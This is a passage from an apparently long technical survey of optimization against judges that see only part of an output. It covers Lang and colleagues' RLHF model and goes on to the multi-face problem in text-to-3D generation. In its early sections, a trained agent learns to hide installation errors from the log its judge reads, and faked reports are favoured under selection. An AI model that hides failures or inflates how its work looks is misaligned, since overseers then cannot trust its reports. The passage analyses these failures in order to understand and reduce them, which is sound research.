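Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to goals the agent has adopted as its own. Effort on each dimension has diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that, under these conditions, the agent puts no more effort into each dimension the evaluation doesn't cover than the best allocation would. It puts in strictly less if both its own allocation and the best one give some effort to every dimension.

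For example, suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only the first dimension, with r = w. At λ = ½ the agent's weights are 1 and ½, so it splits its effort 80/20 instead of 50/50, and true value falls by only about 5%. Under these assumptions distortion is certain but may be small, whereas an agent that follows only the score puts no effort into the second dimension.

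Their result about tools concerns unseen relations between tools. With T tools, an agent's work has at least one quality dimension per tool, plus one for each pair that interacts, such as whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Five checks per tool then cover up to 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and up to 10% with 100. As tools are added, coverage tends to zero unless the number of checks grows with the square of the number of tools. This calculation counts every dimension equally, though, and most pairs may hardly matter.

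Distortion depends on which features of the output affect the score. A single judge that reads and scores the whole run can make a relation between two tools one of those features. Wang and Huang object that a single score covers only one dimension, however complex the judge is. The objection fails because true value is also a single number, and a judge whose score equalled it would cause no distortion.

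Wang and Huang also propose a *distortion index*, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by its true weight, which developers could calculate before release. Their claim that a covered dimension with an index above 1 gets too much effort isn't true in general. If returns are again square-root and three equally important dimensions have indices of 2, 4 and ½, the first gets about 20% of the effort when it should get one-third. Their proof that effort follows the ranking of the indices also assumes the dimensions have equal true weights.

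The paper contains no experiments. Wang and Huang cite *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and needlessly long answers as fitting the index, but researchers already knew of both behaviors, so neither tests a prediction made in advance. As a clear test, they propose giving the same base model more and more tools and measuring quality on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. They list controlled experiments on the paper's quantitative predictions as future work.

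### A judge who guesses what the view leaves out

People rarely give the unseen part no credit at all. They guess. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built such guesses into a model of reinforcement learning from human feedback. An output x is now a whole run, meaning a sequence of states of the world, and the view o = v(x) is the sequence of observations that the judge receives. On seeing o, the judge assigns each possible run x a probability B(x | o). These probabilities form the *belief matrix* B, with one row for each view and one column for each run. The judge's score for a view is the true value that they expect,

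J(o) = Σₓ B(x | o) V(x), or in matrix form J = BV.

The judge compares pairs of runs as in Christiano and colleagues' method, but uses expected values instead of true ones. Standard training software treats the comparisons as if the judge saw everything. If the view is a deterministic function of the run and comparisons are unlimited, the software infers, up to a constant, J(v(x)), which Lang and colleagues call the *observation return*. Training therefore maximizes the average score S(π) instead of the average true value V(π).

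Two kinds of error can separate score and value in a run:

overestimation E⁺(x) = max(0, J(v(x)) − V(x)),
underestimation E⁻(x) = max(0, V(x) − J(v(x))).

E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the average overestimation and underestimation under a policy π. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has both more overestimation and a higher score than a reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if it has less underestimation but also less true value than the reference policy, so that it gives up value to make its work better understood. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time to plan. Neither definition requires intent.

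Their Theorem 4.5 assumes deterministic views. Take a policy π̂ that maximizes the score but not true value, and a policy π* that maximizes true value but not the score. Then relative to π*, π̂ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that E⁺(x) − E⁻(x) equals J(v(x)) − V(x) for every run. Averaging gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = S(π) − V(π).

Since π̂ has a higher score and a lower true value than π*, the right-hand side is larger for π̂, so π̂ must have higher overestimation or lower underestimation. The theorem helps classify failures, but it doesn't imply anything about how large or common they are.

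### Hiding error messages from a log

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The judge sees only a log. The agent can add a short instruction to the command that keeps error messages out of the log but still lets a successful installation show up.

The drivers alone are worth 1 point, and drivers plus a working CUDA are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total down to −4, and hiding the failure subtracts another r points. Suppose r = 1 and the installation has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the log shows only the drivers, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. If the judge considers these equally likely, it gives the log ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

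| Policy | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The policy that hides errors gets the highest score, although it is worth less than the one that logs them. This is deceptive inflation, because its average overestimation is 1.5, compared with zero for honest logging. Hiding errors no longer gets the highest score only if the judge's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% here. Lang and colleagues trained reward models for a range of penalties and levels of suspicion, and the learned behaviour switched exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

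A more suspicious judge can cause overjustification, where training favours a worse action because it shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. If the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But a judge who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure scores stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5 and scores −2.5, so training favours the attempt even though it will probably fail.

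The gap between score and value disappears if the judge knows the policy and reasons perfectly. Under the hiding policy, a log that shows only the drivers always means a hidden failure. A judge who knew this would give it −5, and the average score would drop to 3, below the 3.5 for honest logging. Lang and colleagues prove that S(π) = V(π) for every policy under these conditions, even though the judge still sees only part of each run. Such a judge could ignore the log and work out the policy's average value. They call the assumption unrealistic, but it helps explain why a frozen judge is dangerous. An estimate that 50% of silent logs hide failures might have been accurate for an earlier policy, but it becomes wrong when training changes that rate.

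### What feedback leaves undetermined

Training software might do better if it knew the judge's belief matrix and corrected for it. But the judge's choices depend on V only through BV, so adding anything in the null space of B to V changes no choice. Lang and colleagues also assume that the value of a run is a sum of rewards for the states it passes through, with later rewards possibly discounted. This rules out some candidates. If Γ is the matrix that converts rewards for states into values for runs, what remains is

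ker B ∩ im Γ,

meaning the null space of B restricted to values that Γ can produce. Lang and colleagues call this the *ambiguity*. By their Theorem 5.2, even unlimited comparisons determine V only up to a constant and an element of the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, the ambiguity is dangerous. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the instruction that hides errors, so feedback determines only a weighted average of the values of these two outcomes. A reward function can add a huge bonus for success with the instruction, subtract enough from success without it to keep the average the same, and still fit every comparison. A policy trained on that reward function will hide errors.

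A second example has no ambiguity. The agent installs Python and then NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log, but the agent can choose a verbose log, which the judge dislikes reading. Lang and colleagues tested both examples with r = 1, comparing standard training with training that is given B.

| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief about a silent log | Standard training | Training that knows B | Best policy |
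|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log errors | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop after Python | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install with verbose log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the judge's partial view restored the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure to remaining ambiguity. The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, so they attribute its success to luck. The theory therefore explains only two of the successes, both in tiny simulated tasks where the software received the belief matrix B and the exact choice probabilities. They also prove that a small error in B causes only a small error in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity,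 but nobody has a belief matrix for real people to start from.

Sometimes no way of scoring the views will lead the agent to aim for the best result, and the judge has to be given a different view. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent can aim for result a, b or c. Result c is the best but looks the same as b, and attempts at c occasionally end in a. If the judge scores the appearance shared by b and c higher than that of a, the agent does best by aiming for b, which produces that appearance more reliably. If the judge scores a higher, the agent aims for a. Aiming for c is never the best way to score unless the judge scores both appearances equally.

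### Why a reference penalty protects the unseen part

Most of these models let the optimizer go anywhere that the score allows. The reference penalty in most RLHF training changes the prediction for the unseen part. With the judge's score as the reward, the policy maximizes, for a given prompt,

average of J(v(x)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Define a candidate policy π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(J(v(x))/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

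β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π = π*. So the optimum is π*, the reference distribution times exp(score/β). (Cross and colleagues use the same formula for their standard example of an optimizer, with 1/β as its "optimizing power".)

Two outputs with the same view have the same score, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model, and for every view o,

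π*(x | o) = π_ref(x | o).

Training changes how often each view occurs but not the distribution of hidden parts given that view. Best-of-n selection does the same if it breaks ties at random. The n outputs come from the reference model, and the judge chooses among them using only their views, so it cannot favour one hidden part over another when the views are identical.

Suppose that 10% of a model's reports are faked, and that 90% of the faked reports and 20% of the honest ones look excellent. Out of 1,000 reports, 90 faked and 180 honest ones look excellent. If the judge distinguishes only excellent-looking reports from the rest, selecting them can raise the faked share from 10% to at most one third. The share is about 24% with best-of-4 and about 33% with best-of-16, and more samples would barely raise it. Two thirds of the selected reports are still honest, even though the judge doesn't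 reward honesty.

Selection can also improve the unseen part. If 90% of the honest reports and 20% of the faked ones look excellent, selecting excellent reports reduces the faked share from 10% to 2.4%. In general, as β falls, average true value rises while its covariance with the score under the current policy is positive, and falls while that covariance is negative. Whether optimization helps the unseen part therefore depends on which outputs looked good before training.

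### When the protection fails

The protection covers only the part of the output that the judge doesn't see. If the judge misreads a visible flaw, selection can act on it until every selected output has it.

Rare views can also undo it. In the example, looking excellent multiplied the odds of a fake by 90/20, or 4.5, taking them from 1:9 to 1:2. Now suppose that ten reports in a million look flawless, that the judge scores these higher than excellent ones, and that nine of the ten are faked. Under light selection, about one third of the selected reports are still fakes, but under strong selection 90% are, because almost every selected report now looks flawless. The share of fakes among flawless-looking reports hasn't changed. The resource constraint matters again for the same reason. If honest work takes effort away from polish, the most polished reports from the reference model tend to have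 too little work behind them, so a strong enough push toward polish leads to the neglect that Theorem 1 predicts.

Another failure occurs if the training objective includes a penalty that depends on the hidden part. Suppose it penalizes length and honest reports are longer. The optimum now also multiplies each probability by exp(−penalty/β). If this makes a faked report four times as likely relative to an honest one that looks the same, the odds of fake to honest among excellent-looking reports rise from 1:2 to 2:1, so two thirds of them are fakes. The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model faces the same kind of penalty.

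The derivation also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Real training adjusts parameters that affect the seen and unseen parts together, so a change that improves how a report looks may alter the work behind it. Without a penalty, any mixture of outputs behind the top-scoring views gets the same score, and nothing in the objective preserves the original mixture. Making the latest policy the new reference after each round also weakens the penalty. With exact optimization, ten rounds with penalty weight β have the same effect as one round with weight β/10.

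Finally, the formula assumes that the policy can freely choose the probability of every complete output. This is true of written text but not of an agent's installation, which may fail by chance. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success and a judge with 50% suspicion, suppose the reference model always tries to install CUDA and uses an instruction that hides errors in half of its runs. Before training, half of the successful installations therefore used that instruction. Since hiding scores 4.5 on average and logging 3.5, training at β = 1 raises the share of hiding to 73%, and at β = ¼ to 98%. These shares also apply to the successful installations, whose logs look identical either way, because the agent has to decide whether to hide errors before it knows whether there will be any. Rewarding the agent for concealing failures therefore also makes it use the error-hiding instruction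 in more of its successful installations. Best-of-n selection among finished runs avoids this problem, since the share among successful installations stays at one half.

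## Text-to-3D: why generated objects grow several faces

Text-to-3D programs turn a phrase such as "a corgi" into a digital 3D object. Many of them have produced corgis with a second face on the back of the head. Researchers call this the *multi-face* or *Janus problem*, after the Roman god with two faces. It is a good test of the models in the previous section because the judge is frozen, no reference penalty keeps the object close to a sensible starting point, and anyone can rotate the finished object and count its faces.

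### Score distillation

*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced *score distillation*, the method behind most of the programs discussed here. There were too few captioned 3D models to train a generator on, but image generators had been trained on billions of captioned pictures. DreamFusion therefore builds a 3D object whose pictures score well with an image generator, Google's Imagen.

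Imagen is a *diffusion model*. In training, it received captioned pictures covered in random noise and learned to predict the noise, so that subtracting the prediction would leave a plausible picture for the caption. DreamFusion represents the object as a *neural radiance field*, a small neural network that gives the colour and density at every point in space. For each new prompt the program starts from random settings and repeats five steps:

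1. Pick a random camera position and a random light. The camera can be anywhere on the circle around the object, and from 10 degrees below the horizontal to directly overhead.
2. Render a picture of the object, 64 pixels square.
3. Add random noise to the picture and pass it to Imagen, along with the user's prompt and a phrase for the camera's direction ("front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view").
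4. Subtract the actual noise from the noise that Imagen predicts. The difference shows how to change the picture to make it more probable for that caption.
5. Work out how each setting of the object affects the picture, and adjust the settings to produce that change.

A run takes 15,000 rounds, or about an hour and a half on a four-chip machine. Imagen does not change during the run, and Poole and colleagues call it "an efficient, frozen critic".

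In symbols, let θ be the object's settings and v_c(θ) its picture from camera c. Let ε be the added noise, ε̂ Imagen's prediction, t the noise level and w(t) a weight. The program moves θ against the gradient

average over c, t and ε of w(t) · (ε̂ − ε) · ∂v_c(θ)/∂θ.

The full gradient of Imagen's training objective has another factor, which measures how the prediction changes with the picture. Poole and colleagues leave it out because it takes a lot of computation and is unreliable at low noise levels, and they prove that the shorter formula is the gradient of a different but sensible objective. They also amplify the caption's influence on ε̂ far more than is usual for flat images. This improves quality but pushes the object toward the most typical pictures for its caption.

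### Why a dog with four faces can win

Hong, Ahn and Kim (2023), in *Debiasing Scores and Prompts of 2D Diffusion for View-consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, write the objective as

log p(θ) = Σ_c log p(v_c(θ) | c, prompt) + constant.

DreamFusion scores an object one view at a time, with Imagen as the judge and the log-probability of each picture as the score. It renders four views at once, one on each chip, but Imagen scores each of them separately. The pictures are linked only because they show the same object, so moving an ear changes every picture that shows it. But the front and back of a head share almost no surface, so a face on one hardly affects the picture of the other.

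In a toy example with invented numbers, four cameras are pointed at a dog from the front, left, right and back. The image model gives 10 points to a picture of a dog's face, 8 to a side view and 5 to a back view, because most photographs of dogs show the face. It adds b points if the picture matches the direction in the caption.

| Object | Total score | b = 1 | b = 4 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
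| Correct dog | 31 + 4b | 35 | 47 | 55 |
| Face at front and back | 36 + 3b | 39 | 48 | 54 |
| Face on all four sides | 40 + b | 41 | 44 | 46 |

Since the total is a sum, the winning object has the best-scoring picture for each camera, whatever the other cameras show. A face on the side raises the total when 10 is more than 8 + b, which means b is below 2. A face on the back raises it when b is below 5. The correct dog would win if b were above 5, because the caption would then outweigh the preference for faces. It could also win if the judge subtracted points for every face after the first, but the judge would have to compare pictures to do this. At b = 4, a deduction of slightly more than one point would be enough.

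### Full coverage does not help

The judge scores pictures of every side of the dog. A run renders about 60,000 pictures, four per round, so each 10-degree slice of the circle around the dog gets well over a thousand if the cameras are evenly spread. The extra face remains because no score depends on whether the dog already has a face elsewhere.

DreamFusion's renders don't show the underside of a flat-bottomed object, because the cameras never go far below the horizontal. Colours can also hide an object's shape. A flat board with a squirrel painted on it can look just like a squirrel from some angles, and Poole and colleagues found that optimization sometimes produced such boards. They dealt with this by rendering the object in plain white in some rounds, so that the score depended only on its shape.

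DreamFusion used CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a caption, to test generated objects with and without colour. The score was how often CLIP picked the right caption for a picture from a set of candidates. The paper's reimplementation of Dream Fields, an older method that optimizes coloured pictures against a version of CLIP, scored 78.6% with colour and 1.3% without. DreamFusion's own method, which also optimized white pictures, scored 75.1% with colour and 42.5% without. Adding the white pictures improved the hidden shape, as one would expect if the judge had not been seeing it. But more cameras around the dog would only produce more pictures of faces that already score well.

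Extra faces also don't depend on one side of an object hiding another. In *Visual Anagrams* (2024), Geng, Park and Owens use a diffusion model to make a flat image that fits one prompt as is and another after it is flipped, rotated or cut into pieces and rearranged. One is a snowy mountain village that becomes a horse when turned on its side. At every step, the model predicts the noise for each orientation using that orientation's prompt, and the program realigns the predictions and averages them. Both orientations score well, even though every pixel is visible in each. DreamFusion uses much the same arithmetic, but the incompatible readings it produces are accidental.

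### How often it happens

Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues (2024), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D*, counted failures by hand. They drew 100 prompts from DreamFusion's collection: 25 single objects, 25 combinations of objects, 25 single animals and 25 animals combined with other things, such as a tiger playing the violin. Their count includes missing and extra body parts, such as a corgi with three ears, so it is higher than a count of extra faces alone. For DreamFusion, Magic3D, TextMesh and ProlificDreamer, they had to use open-source re-implementations. The table covers the systems whose image model scores one view at a time. Its last column shows how often CLIP picked the right caption.

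| System | Multi-face or similar failure | Reviewer found a good match to the prompt | CLIP picked the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 69% | 63% | 55% |
| DreamFusion with Perp-Neg | 64% | 56% | 54% |
| Magic3D | 69% | 51% | 52% |
| TextMesh | 58% | 55% | 45% |
| ProlificDreamer | 78% | 72% | 75% |
| DreamGaussian | 87% | 15% | 31% |
| GSGEN | 66% | 64% | 76% |
| GaussianDreamer | 46% | 74% | 71% |

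GSGEN and GaussianDreamer start from a rough shape supplied by a model trained on 3D data, which may explain GaussianDreamer's lower failure rate but evidently helped GSGEN little. ProlificDreamer had one of the highest failure rates and one of the best ratings for matching the prompt. Of its 100 objects, 78 failed and 72 matched well, so at least 50 did both, and a reviewer who checks only whether an object matches the prompt can easily pass a dog with two faces.

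Fei and colleagues also tried to automate the count. Their program compared each frame of a rotating object with the first frame, assuming that a back view should not resemble the front. Its best accuracy was about 50%, even though it had every view of the object at once. The researchers suspect that their frame-comparison software, which included CLIP, represents parts such as eyes and noses poorly.

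Those systems date from 2022 and 2023. Later counts are often lower, but they vary widely. *ConsDreamer* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports several faces on 60% of DreamFusion's objects and on 24% to 48% of those from five newer score-distillation systems, before applying its own fix. *Debiasing Diffusion Priors via 3D Attention for Consistent Gaussian Splatting* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *ConsDreamer*, reports 27% to 47% for three of the same systems. *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, May 2026) reports 73% for DreamFusion, 68% for Magic3D and 58% for LucidDreamer, using 124 prompts.

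LucidDreamer's rate is 24%, 27% or 58%, depending on the study. Zhang and colleagues used an older version of the image model Stable Diffusion than the other two groups, and the prompts differed too. Sample size may also matter. Jin and colleagues' percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which fits a sample of 15 objects per system. None of the three studies counts failures in newer generators that learn directly from 3D models, so these rates describe only score distillation.

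### Automatic scores that reward the fault

In the toy example, the faulty dog wins because the judge gives higher scores to pictures with faces. Measurements with CLIP, which is not usually used to optimize these objects, are consistent with this. Poole and colleagues built a stripped-down version of DreamFusion and added its features back one at a time. The stripped-down version got the highest CLIP score on unshaded colour pictures, although its bulldog had several heads.

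Zhou and colleagues used a version of CLIP to measure how well objects with several faces matched their prompts. These objects averaged 0.340, compared with 0.333 for the output of the group's best method. Jin and colleagues got 0.318 and 0.314 in a similar comparison. The differences are small, but a useful metric would score the multi-faced objects much lower. Both groups explain the result by plotting the score against the camera angle. A normal object scores highest from the front and lower toward the back, where there is less to recognize, while an object with a face on every side scores high all the way round. Both groups recommend looking at the whole curve instead of its average.

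Not every automatic judge favors extra faces. Zhou and colleagues also scored the same objects with ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences between images. It gave the multi-face objects the lowest average of any group, −0.770, compared with 0.707 for their best method. Whether view-by-view scoring favors extra faces therefore depends partly on the judge.

### The image model's preference for front views

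Many researchers blame those preferences. Photographers usually take pictures of animals and people from the front, and captions rarely mention the viewing angle. An image model trained on such pictures may draw a face even when the prompt specifies a back view.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with flat images. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a side view, it produced a proper one 66.3% of the time, but when they asked for a back view, it did so only 28.7% of the time. They counted any image with visible defects as a failure, whatever its direction. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 pictures from LAION-2B, a collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and sorted them by direction with a CLIP-based classifier. Front views were clearly the most common, though the classifier's errors may have affected the result, and Zhang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

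They then recorded the cleaned-up pictures that Stable Diffusion was pushing the object toward during score distillation. Front views were overrepresented even when the cameras were evenly spread. A camera behind the dog can't correct the dog's shape if the image model's cleaned-up version of that view shows a face. Choosing views at random, which stops a policy from preparing for one fixed angle, therefore gives no protection here.

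The wording of the prompt can make the problem worse. Hong and colleagues give the example "back view of a smiling dog". A smile isn't visible from behind, but Stable Diffusion tends to follow "smiling" and draw the front. They use a language model to find words that are unlikely to occur with the requested viewing direction and drop them from the prompt. They also cap the size of the image model's corrections, because the largest ones often add beaks, horns or faces. The cap is tight early, when the overall shape forms, and loosens later to allow fine detail.

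Jin and colleagues traced the preference inside the image model. With a caption asking for the back view of a squirrel, the word "squirrel" still directed the model's attention to the places where a face would go. They describe the resulting mixture of directions as

p(direction) = (1 − ε) · (requested direction) + ε · (directions in the training data),

where ε now stands for the strength of the bias. They assume that ε is far below 1, but then the requested direction would nearly always win, and they would have no explanation for the frequent front views. A success rate of 28.7% for back views would require an ε of at least 0.71, if all the failures were errors of direction. The formula may still be a reasonable description, but only of a strong bias.

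Perp-Neg, a 2023 correction that many later systems include, tries to counter the preference with a *negative prompt*, a description to steer away from. But steering away from "front view of a dog" also steers away from dogs. Perp-Neg therefore splits the influence of the unwanted caption into two parts, one in the same direction as the influence of the wanted caption and one at right angles to it, and steers away only from the second. Zhou and colleagues point out that this fails when the image model treats the face as part of being a dog, because the face then belongs to the first part, which Perp-Neg does not steer away from.

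### Each picture seeks its own maximum

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation*, accept that image models favour front views but locate the fault in the objective. Score distillation minimizes the KL divergence between q, the noisy pictures that the object yields from one camera, and p, the pictures that the image model considers likely. For any q and p,

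KL(q ‖ p) = −(average of log p under q) − H(q),

where the *entropy* H(q) measures how spread out q is. Normally the entropy term stops q from shrinking onto the single most probable picture. But a finished object gives exactly one picture per camera, so all the spread in q comes from the added noise, and H(q) is a constant that optimization can't change. What remains is an instruction to make each picture as probable as possible by itself. If the most probable picture of a dog is its face, every camera pulls toward a face.

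The proposed remedy, *entropic score distillation*, adds a reward for the entropy of the pooled pictures from all cameras. In the toy example, if the left and right sides count as different pictures, the correct dog has four different pictures and an entropy of 2 bits. The dog with faces at front and back has 1.5 bits, and the dog with four faces has 0. The new term depends on all the pictures at once, whereas the image model scores each one separately. But it rewards any difference between pictures, including a cat's face on the back of the dog's head, so the image model's scores are still needed to rule that out.

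Human raters judged the results for 120 prompts, most of them for things with an obvious front. Ordinary score distillation succeeded on 15%, ProlificDreamer's variant on 19% and the entropic version on 56%. The frozen image model was still biased toward front views, so the improvement suggests that the form of the objective matters too. However, the raters judged general success, not just the number of faces. In one example, a dog statue, setting the weight of the entropy term to zero brought the extra faces back, and setting it to one removed them but made the texture less realistic.

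### Correcting the judge, linking the views, or both

*ConsDreamer* compares the two explanations most directly, because Zhou and colleagues add a correction for each, separately and together. The prompt correction calculates how phrases such as "front view" change the image model's internal representation of the word "squirrel", then removes the front and side components and adds the component for the camera's actual direction. Each view is still scored separately.

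The other is a cross-view loss, which takes one picture as a reference and ranks the others by how far their cameras are from the reference camera, allowing for left-right symmetry. It penalizes the object whenever a picture from a farther camera resembles the reference more than a picture from a nearer one does. It doesn't change the image model or its captions.

| Added to the baseline | Several faces | Any inconsistency, including extra limbs |
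|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7% | 97.1% |
| Cross-view loss | 37.1% | 60.0% |
| Perp-Neg | 24.0% | 64.0% |
| Perp-Neg and cross-view loss | 15.3% | 52.7% |
| Prompt correction | 11.4% | 42.0% |
| Prompt correction and cross-view loss | 3.4% | 31.0% |

Either kind of correction removes more than half of the multi-face objects, and the combinations work better than each correction alone. The toy example predicts this if b varies from prompt to prompt. An extra face appears only when the judge overrates it and the total doesn't account for the other views, so weakening either condition helps. The exact percentages are less reliable because they are consistent with samples of a few dozen objects (85.7% and 97.1% are 30 and 34 out of 35, and 3.4% and 31.0% are 1 and 9 out of 29).

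The results also complicate the usual classification of the multi-face problem as an unseen relation. That classification is right if the image model receives only a picture, because nothing in a good picture of a dog's face shows that the camera is behind the dog. But DreamFusion's captions include the direction, so an image model that receives a face with the words "back view" has enough information to give the picture a low score. A high score is then an error in judging that single view. The prompt correction reduces such errors without comparing any views, and it lowered the rate from 85.7% to 11.4%. For these systems, misjudged single views seem to account for much of the problem, although joint scoring can catch many of the same errors.

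Perp-Neg's results are harder to interpret. It reduced the failure rate from 85.7% to 24.0% in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, but only from 69% to 64% in Fei and colleagues' count. Part of the gap may come from the definition of failure, since Fei and colleagues include surplus and missing body parts. On Zhou and colleagues' broader measure, the rate fell from 97.1% to 64.0%, a smaller but still large reduction. The underlying 3D systems also differed, and with 100 prompts, the five-point change in Fei and colleagues' count could be chance. In 2D images, Perp-Neg nearly doubled Stable Diffusion's success rate for back views, from 28.7% to 56.5%, but almost half the pictures were still wrong or defective.

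Zhang and colleagues try to correct the image model using the best of its own images. Their program generates 20 images for a caption such as "back view of a corgi", keeps the three that CLIP rates as the best match, and steers the model's proposals toward the internal layout of those three. This lowered the multi-face rate by 9 to 12 percentage points in three systems, leaving it between 48% and 64%. The remaining errors often appear in views between the front and the side, where traces of eyes or snout remain, while the reference images mostly show the back.

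In *RecDreamer*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) go after the bias in the distribution of directions itself. If p(c) is the share of the model's pictures that show direction c, and f(c) is the share one would like, they replace the model's distribution p(x) with

p̃(x) = p(x) · Σ_c [f(c)/p(c)] · p(c | x),

where p(c | x) is a classifier's estimate of the direction that picture x shows. Suppose 70% of the pictures show the front, 20% a side and 10% the back, and the target is a third each. The formula then multiplies the probability of a clear front view by about 0.48 and that of a clear back view by about 3.3. It can't create directions that the model never draws, so the prompt has to elicit at least some back views.

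Zheng and colleagues report that this reduces repeated faces. However, their objective still scores each view alone and uses the same target distribution for every camera. In the toy example, this would be like raising side and back views to 10 points and setting b to zero, so the correct dog and the dog with four faces would tie at 40. Equal shares remove the reward for an extra face, but the correct dog can score higher only if the score also depends on where the camera is or on the other pictures.

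## Text-to-3D and robotics: judging several views together

One way to make each picture's score depend on the others is to use MVDream as the judge. MVDream is an image generator that draws four pictures of the same object at once, so its corrections to each picture depend on the other three.

### How MVDream compares pictures

*MVDream*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, makes two changes to Stable Diffusion. The first is in *self-attention*, the step in which each patch of a picture uses information from other patches. Stable Diffusion uses only patches from the same picture, while MVDream uses patches from all four pictures, so what the model draws on the back of a head can depend on what it draws on the front. The second change gives the model each camera's position as numbers instead of a phrase such as "back view".

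The model then trained on pictures of about 350,000 digital objects from Objaverse, a public collection. The pictures came in sets of four, taken 90 degrees apart from the same height. About 30% of the time, the model trained on ordinary captioned pictures instead, with both changes switched off.

Giving the model several pictures at once doesn't keep an object consistent if the model compares the wrong places. Shi and colleagues also tried the attention used in many video generators, which links each pixel only to the pixel at the same position in other frames. Objects still changed from one frame to the next, even over a quarter-turn, probably because a point on a turning object moves to a different position in the picture.

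For pictures x₁, …, x_N from cameras c₁, …, c_N, view-by-view scoring adds up the terms log p(xᵢ | cᵢ, prompt). MVDream's objective is instead

log p(x₁, …, x_N | c₁, …, c_N, prompt).

If both use the same underlying probabilities, the joint score equals the sum of the separate scores plus

log [ p(x₁, …, x_N) / (p(x₁) · … · p(x_N)) ],

with the cameras and prompt left out for brevity. This extra term is positive when the pictures occur together more often than they would by chance, and strongly negative when they almost never do.

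Shi and colleagues give the example of an eagle that looks straight ahead in the front view and to its right in the back view. Suppose that half of all eagles look ahead and half look right. Each picture then has probability ½ for its camera, so scoring each view separately gives mismatched and matching pairs the same score. The joint probability, however, is ½ for each matching pair and 0 for each mismatched pair. This is the 2×2 grid again, where a single-view judge has access only to the row and column sums. It is a purer case of an unseen relation than the dog with two faces, because even a single-view judge given the exact camera positions would detect no error in either picture.

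To test how much the number of pictures matters, Shi and colleagues trained three versions of the model that differed only in whether they handled one, two or four at a time. Although all three received the camera positions, the one-picture version still produced severe multi-face problems. The two-picture version produced far fewer, and the four-picture version hardly any. The evidence is a set of example objects rather than a count of failures.

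Shi and colleagues attribute the one-picture result partly to imperfect camera labels. If the objects in the training data don't all face the same way, a camera's position doesn't determine whether its picture should show a face. A model that receives four pictures may not need to identify the front, as long as it has learned that only one picture should show a face.

### No failures in 100 prompts

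Fei and colleagues counted failures by hand and found no extra faces and no missing or surplus body parts in MVDream's 100 objects. A true failure rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result, but DreamFusion failed on 69 of the same prompts. Changing the judge within a single program, DreamGaussian, had a similar effect, reducing failures from 87 prompts with its usual judge to 8 with MVDream.

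Fei and colleagues also built their own two-stage system. MVDream is the only judge for the first 2,000 steps. The second stage, which lasts another 1,000 steps, adds Stable Diffusion as a second judge that scores single views and has half of MVDream's weight. This stage is meant to add realistic detail.

| System | Multi-face or similar failure | Reviewer found a good match to the prompt | CLIP picked the right caption | Distance from realistic pictures (lower is better) |
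|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDream | 0% | 73% | 64% | 81 |
| First stage only | 1% | 76% | 57% | 94 |
| Both stages | 6% | 78% | 74% | 79 |

MVDream kept scoring objects throughout the refinement, but some extra faces appeared anyway. When a program adds the two judges' scores, a face on the back of the head raises the total whenever it raises the single-view judge's score by more than it lowers the joint judge's. The rise from 1 to 6 failures could be chance, but Fei and colleagues also show objects after 300, 500 and 1,000 refinement steps, and as the steps increase, the detail gets sharper and extra faces emerge.

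The gain in realism is probably smaller than the last column suggests. That column measures the distance between pictures of the objects and pictures from Stable Diffusion, which is also the judge that the refinement adds. Optimizing against a model should bring the objects closer to that model's pictures. Still, the objects in Fei and colleagues' example images look more realistic after refinement, and CLIP recognized the refined objects more often.

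### What joint judges cost

A joint judge needs sets of pictures that show the same object from known positions, and these are much rarer than single photographs. Shi and colleagues found that the lighting and textures in MDVream's pictures resemble those in its 3D training data. The pictures are also only 256 pixels square, half the width of those from the original Stable Diffusion. Training on 3D data alone made image quality worse, so the team mixed in ordinary pictures.

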